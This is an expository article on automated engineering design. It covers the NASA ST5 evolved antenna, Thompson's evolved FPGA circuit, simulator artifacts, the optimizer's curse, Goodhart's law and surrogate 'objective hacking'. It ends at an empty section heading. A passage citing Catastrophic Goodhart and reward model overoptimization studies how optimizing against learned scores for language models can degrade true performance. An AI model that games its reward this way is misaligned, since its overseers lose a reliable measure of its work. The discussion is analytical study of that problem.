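# Strange but valid designs versus designs that depend on unmodeled effects

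## Automated design, the designer's model, and the kinds of surprising design

In automated design, a computer program does part of an engineer's work by generating candidate designs, scoring them, and making new candidates from those that scored well. One such program produced a tangle of bent wire that NASA engineers built as an antenna for the Space Technology 5 (ST5) spacecraft. The antenna relied on effects already included in their electromagnetic simulation. Another program produced a chip circuit that could tell two audio tones apart. The circuit performed worse when its maker, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex, disabled a few cells that had no wired connection to the rest of it.

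Strange but valid designs and designs that depend on unmodeled effects both look unlike an engineer's work, so appearance is almost useless for telling them apart. They differ in whether the designer's model of how such things behave already included the effects that make the design work. That model can be incomplete, and a simulation based on it can be wrong. An automated search can end up relying on either flaw.

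### How a program searches for a design

The program needs a way to represent designs as data. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose internal connections can be changed by software. He wrote each candidate circuit as a string of 1,800 bits that set the functions and connections of a 10 by 10 block of cells. There are $2^{1800}$ such strings, or about $10^{542}$. In *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003) wrote some of their candidates for the spacecraft antenna as small programs of drawing commands (go forward and leave a wire, turn about an axis). Each program draws one arm of an antenna with four identical arms.

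It also needs a score, called a fitness function, that measures how well a candidate does what the designer wants. For a legged robot, the score might be the distance it walks before it falls, an example from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), which collects first-hand anecdotes from researchers who work with such programs.

Both the antenna and the circuit came from an evolutionary algorithm, which copies the candidates with better scores, changes the copies at random, scores the new batch and repeats. Thompson's version used batches of fifty, starting from fifty random strings, none of which could do the task. Each round kept the best string unchanged and filled the other 49 places with offspring of parents that the program drew at random, favoring higher ranks, so that the best string had on average twice as many offspring as the middle-ranked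 one. The program often spliced two parents together, and it altered about 2.7 bits in each new string. The circuit Thompson later analyzed came from round 5,000. The algorithm never uses an account of why a candidate scored well, so a change that raises the score tends to stay, whatever the reason.

Topology optimization, a family of methods for laying out material in a structure, replaces the random changes with calculus. The program divides a region into small cells and gives each cell $i$ a density $\rho_i$ between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). It then calculates how the score $S$ would respond to a slight change in each density, and it moves all the densities a small step in the direction that improves the score:

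$$\rho_i \leftarrow \rho_i + \eta \, \frac{\partial S}{\partial \rho_i},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step and further rules keep the densities within bounds and limit the total material. There is no population and no mutation, but the final shape again comes out of many small steps, each of which answers only to the score.

Engineers cannot work like this, Thompson explains, because a person designing his circuit on paper would have to keep track of the coupled equations for every piece of metal, oxide and doped silicon throughout the job. Engineers therefore break a system into parts that they can follow one at a time, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat this at higher levels. Much of what makes a design look sensible comes from this procedure, which a search program does not need. A search that nobody has restricted to conventional forms therefore normally produces strange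 designs (designs unlike what experts would produce), some of them good and others bad.

### Calculating the score or measuring it

The program can score a candidate in simulation, by calculating what it would do, or on hardware, by measuring a physical copy. Researchers on evolvable hardware call the first method "extrinsic" and the second "intrinsic". The ST5 team scored candidates in simulation, with an established electromagnetics code. Thompson loaded every candidate onto the chip, played it ten half-second bursts of tone, and measured the output voltage.

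Measurement is slow. Fifty candidates over 5,000 rounds make 250,000 trials, which at five seconds each take about two weeks without a break (Thompson gives two to three weeks for the whole experiment). Robots are slower still. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, cites an experiment in which a small wheeled robot took 65 hours to evolve collision-free driving over 100 generations. He adds that batteries run down, machines break, and a person or device has to return the robot to the start. A simulation avoids these problems and can run faster than real time.

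According to Jakobi, the drawback of simulation is that it cannot perfectly copy the universe. A simulation includes only a finite set of real features and processes, and it models even those somewhat inaccurately.

### The designer's model and three classes of effect

The designer's model is the set of physical effects and assumptions that the designer uses to predict what a design will do. Thompson uses the phrase for the idealized picture of a chip that conventional design depends on. In that picture a logic gate outputs 0 or 1, but a physical gate is a small group of transistors with very high amplification, whose output is usually at one extreme or the other. Digital designers follow rules that make this behavior reliable, so they can predict what the chip will do by treating its signals as zeros and ones. If someone connects the gates in ways the rules forbid, the transistors still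 do something, but designers can no longer use the digital model to predict what.

A designer who knows every assumption in a model can still be surprised by a design, because the model can include effects the designer never thought of. Someone who adopts the equations of electromagnetism also adopts every interaction between bent wires that those equations imply, including many that no one has worked out. Lehman and colleagues recall the theoretical result that, for many programs, no one can predict the outcome without running them.

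A simulation is a program that someone writes from such a model, and it picks up extra properties on the way. That leaves three kinds of effect to distinguish:

- A modeled effect is real, and the designer's model contains it. The currents that Lohn and colleagues' simulation calculated in the arms of the ST5 antenna belong here.
- An unmodeled effect is real, but the designer's model leaves it out, as the digital model leaves out whatever passed between the unconnected cells in Thompson's circuit.
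- A simulator artifact is in the simulation and not in the world. Lehman and colleagues report one from 1997, when Robert Feldt evolved control software for the cable brakes that stop aircraft on a carrier. Enormous braking forces overflowed the largest number the program could store, the program recorded them as zero, and the controllers responsible got near-perfect scores for gentleness.

Jakobi drew nearly the same distinctions for robots. His "base set" is the set of real interactions that a simulation sets out to reproduce, and his "implementation aspects" are features that have no basis in reality but that a controller can come to depend on. His account shows that artifacts can arise without a bug. Suppose the designer knows only that a sensor returns some value between 0 and 13 when it points in a given direction. The program has to return a particular value, perhaps 7 every time or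 perhaps a random draw, and a controller may come to depend on that choice. Any simulation that covers part of the world has gaps like this one, which the programmer must fill with something.

The border is less sharp than the list suggests, because a model can include a real effect but give it the wrong size. Jakobi requires a controller to rely only on the base set and, separately, to tolerate errors in how the simulation renders that set. In terms of the three classes, a design depends on an artifact if it needs the exact wrong value, but not if it works across a range that includes both the wrong value and the right one. Many artifacts are harmless in this sense. The ST5 program, for example, treated the metal surface under the antenna as an infinite plane to save computing time, and the team then recalculated the designs on a plate of the spacecraft's real shape and size.

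### What the place of scoring allows

Selection acts on differences in score. If two candidates differ only in how they use a physical effect that the simulation leaves out, they get the same score, and selection favors neither. A design can therefore score well in simulation because of an artifact, but not because of physics that the simulation lacks. When candidates are tested on hardware, every real effect present acts on them, whether or not anyone has listed it, and simulator errors cannot raise their scores because no simulator is involved.

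Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*, make the part of this argument that concerns missing physics. The writer of a simulation must specify how each stimulus changes the state of a sensor, and will include only the parts of the environment that seem relevant, since otherwise the calculation would never finish. The experimenter therefore limits what a simulated device can interact with. Taylor (2003), in *Sensor Evolution in Artificial Systems*, describes the same limit in most simulated evolution, where organisms cannot evolve ways of interacting with their environment beyond the mechanisms that the model's designer provided. This seems right, except that the anecdotes show that the limit is set by the program as written, which often allows more than its designer intended, as when Feldt unintentionally provided a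 braking force that wraps round to zero.

The rule concerns only what a search can select for. Physics that a simulation leaves out still acts on the object once someone builds it, and may well ruin it. It may also help, but only by luck, because the search could not have selected for its effects.

Scoring designs in hardware has its own weakness, because the measuring apparatus is hardware too. Thompson averaged the output voltage with an analogue circuit that responded slightly differently to square waves of different frequencies. This was a real physical effect, but it came from the measuring circuit rather than the designs, and it gave a small undeserved score to candidates that merely wired the input to the output. That score was enough to trap the search, so Thompson had to calibrate the formula to give such circuits zero.

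Scoring designs on hardware also doesn't force them to use unusual physical effects. Lehman and colleagues describe two-wheeled robots that Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved physically to drive toward a light. The textbook solution steers with small corrections to left and right. Many of the evolved robots instead spun their way to the light in loops, and some backed into it, but their wheels, motors and light sensors fully explain this behavior. The researchers found that spinning prevailed because a large share of the possible settings produce it, while the textbook behavior needs a delicate balance. Spinning also held up better at high motor speeds and across differences between individual robots.

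A score can also reward the wrong thing even when every effect the design relies on is real and in the model. Lehman and colleagues mention an evolved lens system that beat earlier solutions by a factor of two but contained a lens more than 20 meters thick. The specification had no limit on lens thickness, a problem that a more accurate physics model would not have fixed.

### Familiar, understood and modeled

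People who discuss evolved designs often confuse three properties. A design is familiar if experts would have designed it themselves. It is understood if someone can explain why it works. It is modeled if the designer's model includes the effects it relies on. A design can have any one of these properties without the others.

The ST5 antenna shows that a design can be modeled without being fully understood. Lohn and colleagues could calculate how the antenna would perform, and they confirmed its performance on a prototype in a test chamber, but their paper does not explain what each bend contributes. They remark that expert designers would probably not have produced it. The opposite happened in one of Paul Layzell's attempts to evolve oscillators, where a circuit amplified radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own. The explanation is short and complete, but it depends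 on an effect that nobody had included in the model. A familiar design can also depend on an unmodeled effect, as when a textbook oscillator starts only because of stray capacitance in its test board.

| Design | Reported by | Familiar? | Understood? | Effects it depends on | Where scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed helical antenna for ST5 | Lohn and colleagues | yes | yes | modeled | no automated search |
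| Evolved bent-wire antenna for ST5 | Lohn and colleagues | no | in part | modeled | simulation |
| Spinning light-seeking robots | Lehman and colleagues | no | yes | modeled | hardware |
| "Oscillator" that amplified radio signals | Bird and Layzell | no | yes | unmodeled | hardware |
| Tone discriminator | Thompson | no | in part | unmodeled | hardware |
| Aircraft brake controller | Lehman and colleagues | no | yes | simulator artifact | simulation |

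The column of effects matters most to anyone who must rely on a design. An explanation is useful, but the model must include the relevant effects for them to calculate what happens at a new temperature or with a thicker wire. The ST5 team could make such calculations without much of an explanation for their design.

Lehman and colleagues sort their anecdotes differently, by how the result compared with what the experimenter wanted. Thompson's circuit did the job it was evolved for, so it appears under "Unexpected, Yet Valid, Solutions" with the spinning robots. That is fair by their criterion, but it groups together two cases that differ in a way that matters to an engineer. The spinning held up across different robots, whereas Thompson suspected that his circuit's behavior was tailored to a single chip.

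### Relative to which model, and when

Whether an effect is unmodeled depends on whose model we mean and on the date. Nothing in Thompson's chip went beyond semiconductor physics. The interaction between unconnected cells was outside the model that digital designers use, but a specialist in interference between neighboring circuits might have considered it as a possible cause from the start.

A designer can extend a model to include an effect it previously left out. Some of the circuits that Layzell evolved stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to observe them, because they had been using the instrument, which has an impedance of 10 million ohms, as a path to ground. When he represented the oscilloscope as a resistance in a simulation, the simulated circuit worked, so the effect was now modeled even though the design had not changed. The same approach failed for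 his evolved oscillators, which lacked the capacitors that normally set the timing. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance he expected in the physical circuit did not oscillate, so whatever the oscillators depended on remained outside the model.

A design that depends on an artifact will probably fail as soon as someone builds it, but one that depends on an unmodeled effect may work very well, because the effect is real. Thompson's circuit, for example, performed perfectly over the 10 °C range of temperatures that occurred in the laboratory during its evolution. However, the designer has no basis for predicting when such a design will stop working, because the model leaves out the effect.

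Bird and Layzell describe a case where that ignorance was almost total. Some of the oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, despite good power supplies and extensive mains filtering. Reloading the same circuit made it work again, whether the iron was on or off. But it would not start if the programmable switches that form its connections were set in a different order, which suggests that it needed some initial condition, perhaps a stored charge, that only the original order produced.

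## Why a search finds the errors in its model

A search makes accidents like the soldering iron case much more common than chance alone would. A design can score high because it is good or because the scoring is wrong in its favor, and picking the highest score selects for both.

### Splitting the score in two

Write the score of a candidate as

$$S = V + E,$$

where $V$ is the true performance and $E$ is the model's error, the amount by which the score exceeds the true performance. Suppose that $V$ and $E$ vary independently from candidate to candidate, each with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around zero. What is the average true performance of the candidates that have a given score?

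Divide $V$ into a part proportional to the score and a remainder, $V = kS + R$, and choose $k$ so that $R$ has no correlation with $S$. Because $V$ and $E$ are independent, the covariance of $V$ with $S$ is just the variance of $V$, which gives

$$k = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(V,S)}{\operatorname{var}(S)} = \frac{\operatorname{var}(V)}{\operatorname{var}(V)+\operatorname{var}(E)}.$$

With normal distributions, a remainder that has no correlation with $S$ is also independent of it, so $R$ averages zero at every score. Therefore

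$$\operatorname{mean}(V \mid S) = S \cdot \frac{\operatorname{var}(V)}{\operatorname{var}(V)+\operatorname{var}(E)}.$$

If the error varies as much as the true performance does, half of any high score is error on average. The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.86. With $V$ of standard deviation 1, that gives these averages:

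| Candidates | Standard deviation of error | Best score | True value of that design | Error in its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 5.44 | 4.35 | 1.09 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

With a perfect model, the search would have found a design worth 3.24 among the first thousand candidates, so errors of standard deviation 1 reduce the possible gain by almost a third. Searching a thousand times as many candidates still yields a better design here, but the model's score overstates its value by more.

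### The optimizer's curse

The same thing happens to anyone who chooses by estimates. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a decision maker who always takes the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment on average, even if every single estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof that takes two lines. Let $w$ be the option with the highest estimate and $b$ the option that is truly best. Then $S_w \ge S_b$, because $w$ won, and $V_w \le V_b$, because $b$ is best, so

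$$S_w - V_w \;\ge\; S_b - V_b.$$

The right-hand side averages zero because the estimate for the truly best option is as unbiased as the others, so the left-hand side must average at least zero. The proof doesn't need normal distributions, and the errors of different options can be correlated.

With three equally good options, the expected disappointment is 0.85 times the standard deviation of the estimates, and with ten it is 1.54 times. It is smaller when the options differ in true value, because the choice then depends more on those differences and less on errors in the estimates. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the original paper gave 0.22, but that number came from a faulty simulation, and *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised it to 0.54.

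The damage from a model error depends mostly on how much the error varies between candidates. If a simulation overstates the performance of every antenna by 10 units, the ranking stays the same, so the error does not steer the search toward any particular design.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy and combine it with a prior expectation, which in the normal case means multiplying the score by $k$. When $k$ is the same for every candidate, this lowers the forecast but does not change which design is chosen. The choice can change when the model is less reliable for some designs than for others. For example, a score of 3 with an error standard deviation of 0.5 implies a true value of 2.4 on average, whereas a score of 5 with an error standard deviation of 2 implies only 1.0, so the design with the lower score is the better choice. Ben-Haim's practical objection is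 that the designer needs a source for these distributions.

### A few very large errors

Assuming normal errors is optimistic. Many simulations are accurate for nearly all designs and badly wrong for a few, like the program in which Feldt's braking forces overflowed to zero. Suppose the error has standard deviation 0.5 for 99 designs in 100, and standard deviation 10 for the other one, where the calculation breaks down. The average squared error over all designs is then about 1.25. If the errors were normal with that same average squared error, the best-scoring of 1,000 candidates would have a true value of about 2.2.

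Here, however, a broken design wins about 97 times in 100, typically with a score of around 15 and a true value of around 0.15. Over all outcomes, the winner's true value averages about 0.2, hardly more than the average of zero for a design picked at random. A search through only ten candidates would average about 1.3, because those ten would usually include no broken designs.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result. The paper is about the learned scores that developers use to train language models, but its theorems apply to any sum of two independent random quantities. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the error is heavy-tailed (with some regularity conditions) and true performance has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true value of the candidates above a threshold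 returns to the average of all candidates as the threshold rises. This happens because an enormous score most likely comes from an enormous error added to an ordinary design. If instead the error's tail is thin enough, as a normal distribution's is, and true performance has no upper limit, the average true value grows without bound. The example above belongs to this second case, because it uses a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, but no realistic search would reach scores high enough for the thin tail to matter.

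### Goodhart's law

The "Goodhart" in that title is the economist Charles Goodhart, whose law is usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They too prove that the tail of the discrepancy determines which form applies.

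*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the failures by mechanism. In the regressional variant, which the algebra above describes, the measure equals the goal plus normally distributed noise, so selecting for the measure also selects for noise.

In the extremal variant, selection moves the candidates into a region where the measure no longer tracks the goal. This can happen because the model is too simple, as when someone fits a straight line or a low-order polynomial to data where the higher-order terms are tiny, and the search then moves to where those terms are large. It can also happen because the regime changes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design tolerance. Both descriptions apply well to engineering simulations. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional and extremal variants to interpolation and extrapolation,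 and says the extremal one is harder to anticipate because behavior changes sharply. Smith and Winkler's correction handles the regressional variant, but someone who doesn't know that the regime has changed will use the wrong variance for the error and correct too little.

The causal variant arises when optimizing changes the relationship between the measure and the goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a builder uses a model of wind speed to place windmills and builds so many that they change the wind. The adversarial variant requires a second agent with its own goals. An evolutionary algorithm that changes bits at random has no goals, so saying that a search "cheats" its simulator is only a figure of speech for the first two mechanisms.

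### Searching on a learned model

Engineers increasingly replace a slow simulation with a surrogate, a program (usually a neural network) that learns from examples to predict what the simulation would return. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the extreme case, where the designer has a fixed set of designs with known performance and can't test any more during the search. The basic method fits a network $f$ to those data by minimizing the average squared error, then changes a design in small steps that increase $f$, as topology optimization does with its score. Nothing in this method keeps the design near the data, so the steps can lead to a region where $f$ is high only because it is wrong. Kim and colleagues call this "objective hacking".

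*Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026) describes a program that optimized an airfoil (the cross-section of a wing) together with the control of the aircraft, using a network that outputs a confidence level with each prediction. Without a requirement that confidence stay high, the predicted cost fell by 17 percent, from 192 to 160, and confidence dropped almost to zero. The resulting airfoil was a third as thick as it was long, and its upper surface crossed its lower one. XFoil, an established program for calculating the flow around airfoils, failed at 92 percent of the operating points near the flight path, and at the others the network's median error was 13 percent. With the requirement, the median error was 3.5 percent.

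*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this kind of trouble arises. Several optimizers and AI agents designed wings, mostly using a surrogate that takes about a second per wing, and chosen wings were checked with a full flow simulation that takes around 30 processor-core hours. Of 6,629 requests for a full simulation, 4,009 returned no score. In 2,730 of those, the program couldn't divide the space around the wing into a usable grid of cells, although the same procedure worked for 999 of 1,000 wings from the surrogate's source data. That comparison is a little unfair, since those 1,000 had all succeeded before. Still, the surrogate had learned only from simulations that finished, and it often predicted strong scores where the full simulation was unreliable. Yang and colleagues note that a failed calculation doesn't prove a wing is physically impossible, so the merit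 of the 4,009 designs is unknown.

A designer would normally check a surrogate by its average accuracy on examples held back from training. That check misses the problem. *HFORD* (2026), on inductors for radio chips, uses the term "optimization illusion" for a surrogate that passes it and yet yields an optimum that fails when an electromagnetic solver recalculates it. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove that a surrogate can have an $R^2$ (the share of the variation that it explains) as close to 1 as one likes and still pick the worst possible candidate. They also bound the optimizer's curse for any number $N$ of candidates. If the errors average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected overestimate of the winner is at most

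$$2\sigma\sqrt{\ln N},$$

which is $5.3\,\sigma$ for 1,000 candidates. The bound grows very slowly with $N$, but rare large errors escape it. If a fraction $p$ of designs have badly inflated scores, the probability that the winner is one of them can grow in proportion to $Np$ until it is close to certainty. An error that affects one design in a thousand would hardly show in a random check of fifty, and a search through a thousand may well find it.

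Ma and Zhao then fitted 432 surrogates to design problems for which they knew the true value of every candidate. In the worst case, the rank correlation between a surrogate's $R^2$ and how much its choices lost was only 0.33. The correlation was 0.89 to 0.99 for a different check, which tests only the candidates the surrogate ranks best, when the number of tests was large. The problems involved choosing settings and architectures for neural networks, so these figures may not apply to wings or circuits.

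Sometimes no method of learning helps. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, recount a proof by Balkanski and Singer about a class of functions with values between 0 and 1. A program can learn these functions accurately on average from a manageable number of samples, and it could easily minimize them if it could query any point. But no program that has only the samples can guarantee a result much closer than 1/2 to the minimum, because the samples are enough to predict the value at almost every point but lack the detail that determines where the minimum lies.

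Qian and colleagues prove that, for some standard search methods and classes of problem, a surrogate needs to be accurate only along the path the search takes. *Aerodynamic Shape Design Space Exploration with Deep Latent Diffusion Model* (2026) gives an example with airfoils. Three surrogates led to strongly curved shapes that had too much drag in the full simulation. A fourth, trained on examples better placed around the starting shape, reached an $R^2$ of about 0.96 along the search path and led to a better airfoil.

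### The same algebra on hardware

When the program scores candidates on hardware, $S$ is performance on the test bench, $V$ is performance in the place of use, and $E$ is the difference between the two. Layzell's circuit got its score by amplifying radio signals from computers that happened to be near the bench, so if it were used in a room without them, most of that score would be $E$.

Repeating a measurement reduces random noise but not this kind of error, because the same chip on the same bench gives a design the same advantage every time. Testing on different chips or benches does reduce it. If the error varies independently from chip to chip, averaging the score over five chips divides the error's variance by five. In the example with 1,000 candidates and an error of standard deviation 1, this would raise the winner's true value from 2.29 to 2.96. Effects common to all five chips, such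 as the laboratory's temperature, would remain.

### Where the argument weakens

The formula assumes that the error is independent of the true performance. That assumption fits a simulator artifact, which adds something to the score that has nothing to do with the real object, but it fits missing physics less well. Suppose a simulation leaves out some loss $H$, so that $V = S - H$. As noted earlier, selection can't act on effects missing from the score. So if $H$ is unrelated to anything the simulation calculates, the winner falls short of its score by the same average amount as every other candidate, and there is no curse.

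In practice the missing loss often grows as the score improves. A program that rewards lightness and ignores buckling will favor thin struts, which buckle most easily, so the search moves toward the very designs for which the omission matters. A search by small steps has a further tendency of this kind. The slope it follows is

$$\nabla S = \nabla V + \nabla E,$$

and near the best design that the physics allows, $\nabla V$ is close to zero. From there on, the error sets the direction.

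Dependence can also overturn the theorem's reassuring conclusion about thin tails. Kwa and colleagues imagine a scoring method that is exact for very good and very bad designs but has a normally distributed error for mediocre ones, those with true values between −1 and 1. The error averages zero at every level of true performance. The highest scores still all go to mediocre designs, because a large error is far more common than an equally large true value. Kwa and colleagues say that the true value of the top-scoring designs approaches 0. It actually approaches 1, the top of the mediocre range, but their conclusion still holds. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports experiments in which true performance fell under heavy optimization against learned scores. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some kind of dependence explains this, since the learned scores they tested seemed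 to have thin tails.

On the other side, a search can do little harm if the model is accurate everywhere it can reach. Suppose that the error never exceeds $\varepsilon$ in either direction. Then, with $w$ again the winner and $b$ the truly best design,

$$V_w \ge S_w - \varepsilon \ge S_b - \varepsilon \ge V_b - 2\varepsilon.$$

The winner is within $2\varepsilon$ of the best possible design, however many candidates the search considers. *ShapeBench* (2026) reports a similar result for airfoils that had to perform well at several operating points. At the designs found by the four best search methods, a surrogate called NeuralFoil agreed with XFoil to within 0.5 percent, and XFoil ranked the designs in the same order. XFoil is also a calculation, so the agreement shows only that the searches didn't exploit differences between the two programs.

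### A surprising score and a surprising shape

The example with rare broken calculations also shows how a designer should read a score. For a candidate drawn at random, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the calculation broke down and the average true value:

| Score | Probability that the calculation broke down | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 4% | 2.3 |
| 4 | 38% | 2.0 |
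| 5 | 96% | 0.2 |
| 6 | 99.9% | 0.1 |

Up to a score of about 3, a higher score means a better design. Above that, it increasingly means an error in the model, and a designer would do better to build the candidate that scored 3 than the one that scored 6. The turning point depends on how good real designs can be. If true performance occasionally makes large jumps, a very high score may be genuine. High scores are therefore most suspect when the designer has independent reason to think performance is limited, such as conservation of energy or a long record of earlier designs.

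An unfamiliar shape is much weaker evidence of a faulty score. Suppose 99 percent of the winning designs with faulty scores look strange, and 90 percent of those with sound scores do too, because nothing in the search favors conventional forms. A designer who put the probability of a fault at 50 percent before seeing a strange shape should then raise it only to 52 percent.

A design's shape matters more when it indicates possible model error. With a surrogate, a strange design is often far from the training examples, where errors are likely to be larger, so its score deserves less trust. Some shapes, such as the checkerboard patterns in topology optimization, are known signs of a particular numerical fault, and others, such as an airfoil whose surfaces cross, are impossible to build regardless of their score.

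## Antennas and radio-frequency chips designed in simulation, then built and measured

A strangely shaped antenna with a high simulated score can work as calculated, as NASA's bent-wire antenna for ST5 did, with one reservation about the measurements. The team had a good simulation and also took precautions in case it was wrong.

### What the antenna had to do

ST5 consisted of three satellites, each about half a meter across and about 25 kilograms in weight, which were to measure the effects of solar activity on the magnetic field around Earth. Each satellite had one antenna on top and one underneath. Under the original plan they would fly a long elliptical orbit, about 35,000 km up, and communicate with a 34-meter dish on the ground. These were the main requirements:

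| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Gain | at least 0 dBic at every angle from 40° to 80° off the vertical axis, all the way round |
| VSWR when transmitting, at 8,470 MHz | below 1.2 |
| VSWR when receiving, at 7,209.125 MHz | below 1.5 |
| Mass | under 165 g |
| Size | within a cylinder 15.24 cm (six inches) high and wide |

Gain compares the power an antenna radiates in one direction with what an imaginary antenna would radiate if it spread the same total power equally in all directions. The unit, dBic, is logarithmic, and the "c" stands for circular polarization, meaning that the wave's electric field rotates as it travels. At 0 dBic, the antenna radiates as much power in that direction as the imaginary one. At 3 dBic it radiates about twice as much, and at −3 dBic about half as much. Since the total power is limited, more gain in one direction means less in another.

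The voltage standing wave ratio, or VSWR, measures how badly the antenna is matched to its cable. Part of the wave that arrives at the antenna bounces back, and the two waves reinforce each other at some points along the cable and partly cancel at others. VSWR is the highest voltage along the cable divided by the lowest. If the reflected wave has a fraction $r$ of the amplitude of the arriving one, then

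$$\text{VSWR} = \frac{1+r}{1-r}.$$

A limit of 1.2 therefore allows an $r$ of 1/11, which means less than 1 percent of the power is reflected, and a limit of 1.5 allows 4 percent. The difficulty was getting a wide, circularly polarized beam and a good match at two frequencies more than 1,200 MHz apart.

NASA had also hired a contractor, the Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University, which designed a quadrifilar helix (four wires wound around a common axis) by conventional methods. The contractor aimed at an additional "desired" pattern with more gain near the horizon. Its helix did not strictly meet the required pattern, but the mission managers accepted it. Because the two teams had different targets, any comparison of their antennas depends on which target is used. The NASA team called its first two evolved antennas comparable to the helix in *An Evolved Antenna for Deployment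 on NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, but Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011) wrote in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* that both outperformed it.

### Two encodings and two scores

The team ran two evolutionary algorithms that each evolved a single arm, then added three copies at 90-degree turns to complete the antenna. One used a population of 200 and evolved the small drawing programs described earlier, which could produce branched arms. The other used a population of 50 and represented an unbranched arm as a list of coordinates, three for the end of each wire.

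The score did not favor short programs, and the drawing programs accumulated unnecessary steps. The best one drew an arm with a single branch, but it turned the drawing direction up to a dozen times in a row where two turns would have been enough.

For the branching antennas, the score was a product of three factors, and lower was better:

$$F = M \times G \times L.$$

$M$ is the product of the adjusted VSWR values at the two frequencies. At the transmit frequency, values below 1.1 count as 1.1, values from 1.1 to 1.15 are unchanged, and a higher value $v$ counts as $v + 2(v - 1.15)$, so a VSWR of 1.3 counts as 1.6. At the receive frequency, the extra penalty starts at 1.25. Both penalties start well before the antenna violates the requirement.

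The other two factors depend on the gain $g$ in about 800 directions, spaced five degrees apart:

$$G = 1 + 0.1 \sum \max(0,\; 0.5 - g), \qquad L = 1 + 0.1\,n,$$

where $n$ is the number of directions in which the gain is below 0.01 dBic. $G$ adds up the shortfalls from a target of 0.5 dBic, and $L$ adds a fixed penalty for each direction that falls below the required level or only just reaches it.

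None of the factors gives an antenna extra credit for exceeding its targets, which limits the damage a broken calculation can do. If the simulation had wrongly calculated an enormous gain for some antenna, that antenna would have won under an open-ended score, but here it could at best have tied with a sound antenna that met every target.

The algorithm for unbranched antennas used a simpler score, which left out VSWR. It squared every shortfall from a target of 3 dBic and added up the squares over both frequencies.

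### The simulation and its safety margins

Lohn and colleagues calculated the gains and VSWR values with the Numerical Electromagnetics Code, version 4 (NEC4), which descends from a program written at Lawrence Livermore Laboratory. It uses a technique called the method of moments. The program divides the wires into short segments and treats the current $I_n$ in each segment as an unknown. Every current creates an electric field at every other segment, which leads to a set of linear equations,

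$$\sum_n Z_{mn} I_n = V_m,$$

where $V_m$ is the voltage applied to segment $m$ (zero everywhere except where the cable connects), and the coefficients $Z_{mn}$ follow from Maxwell's equations and the positions of the segments. The program solves for the currents and adds up their radiation in each direction.

The equations include the interaction between every pair of segments, whatever the antenna's shape. The program can therefore simulate a crooked antenna almost as easily as a straight one, although no one could work out the crooked one's behavior by hand. The approximations are in other parts of the model, such as how it represents joints and surroundings. The satellite was 13 to 15 wavelengths wide, too large to include in every calculation, so the team used an infinite metal plane during the search and recalculated the better designs on a finite one.

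To allow for imprecise manufacturing, the team also scored each branching antenna several times, with small random changes to its joint angles and wire radii, and kept only the worst score. An antenna that needed one angle to be exactly right would do badly in at least some of these trials, whether the sensitivity was real or came from a numerical quirk. Lohn and colleagues noticed that antennas evolved this way also tended to work over a wider range of frequencies.

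Random changes to the wires don't reduce an error that affects all the altered copies alike, such as the infinite plane. The 0.5 dBic target helped with such errors because the team had set it above the required 0 dBic, by about 12 percent in power, to leave room for errors in the simulation.

### In the test chamber

The team built the best antenna from each algorithm and published measurements of the branching one, ST5-3-10. It measured that antenna at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves so that echoes don't disturb the readings.

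Lohn and colleagues report that ST5-3-10 was "100% compliant" with the performance requirements and that the test confirmed this. But the VSWR they measured was slightly above the limits. They attribute this to a mismatch in the test equipment and predict that proper matching would bring the values within the limits.

This explanation is plausible because the limits are so tight that a small fault outside the antenna can push a reading past them. If an antenna just meets the VSWR limit of 1.2 and a connector adds a reflection half as large as the antenna's own, the reading can rise to about 1.3. However, the team offered this explanation after an unwelcome result and did not report a second measurement with the fault corrected, so the claim of VSWR compliance still depends on a prediction. The chamber measurements did confirm the gain.

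The evolved antenna did not need the phasing circuit that the helix used. In simulation, it also needed no matching network, provided that the team made small changes where the cable attached. The team estimated three person-months of work for the first prototype, compared with five for the helix.

### A new orbit and a new antenna

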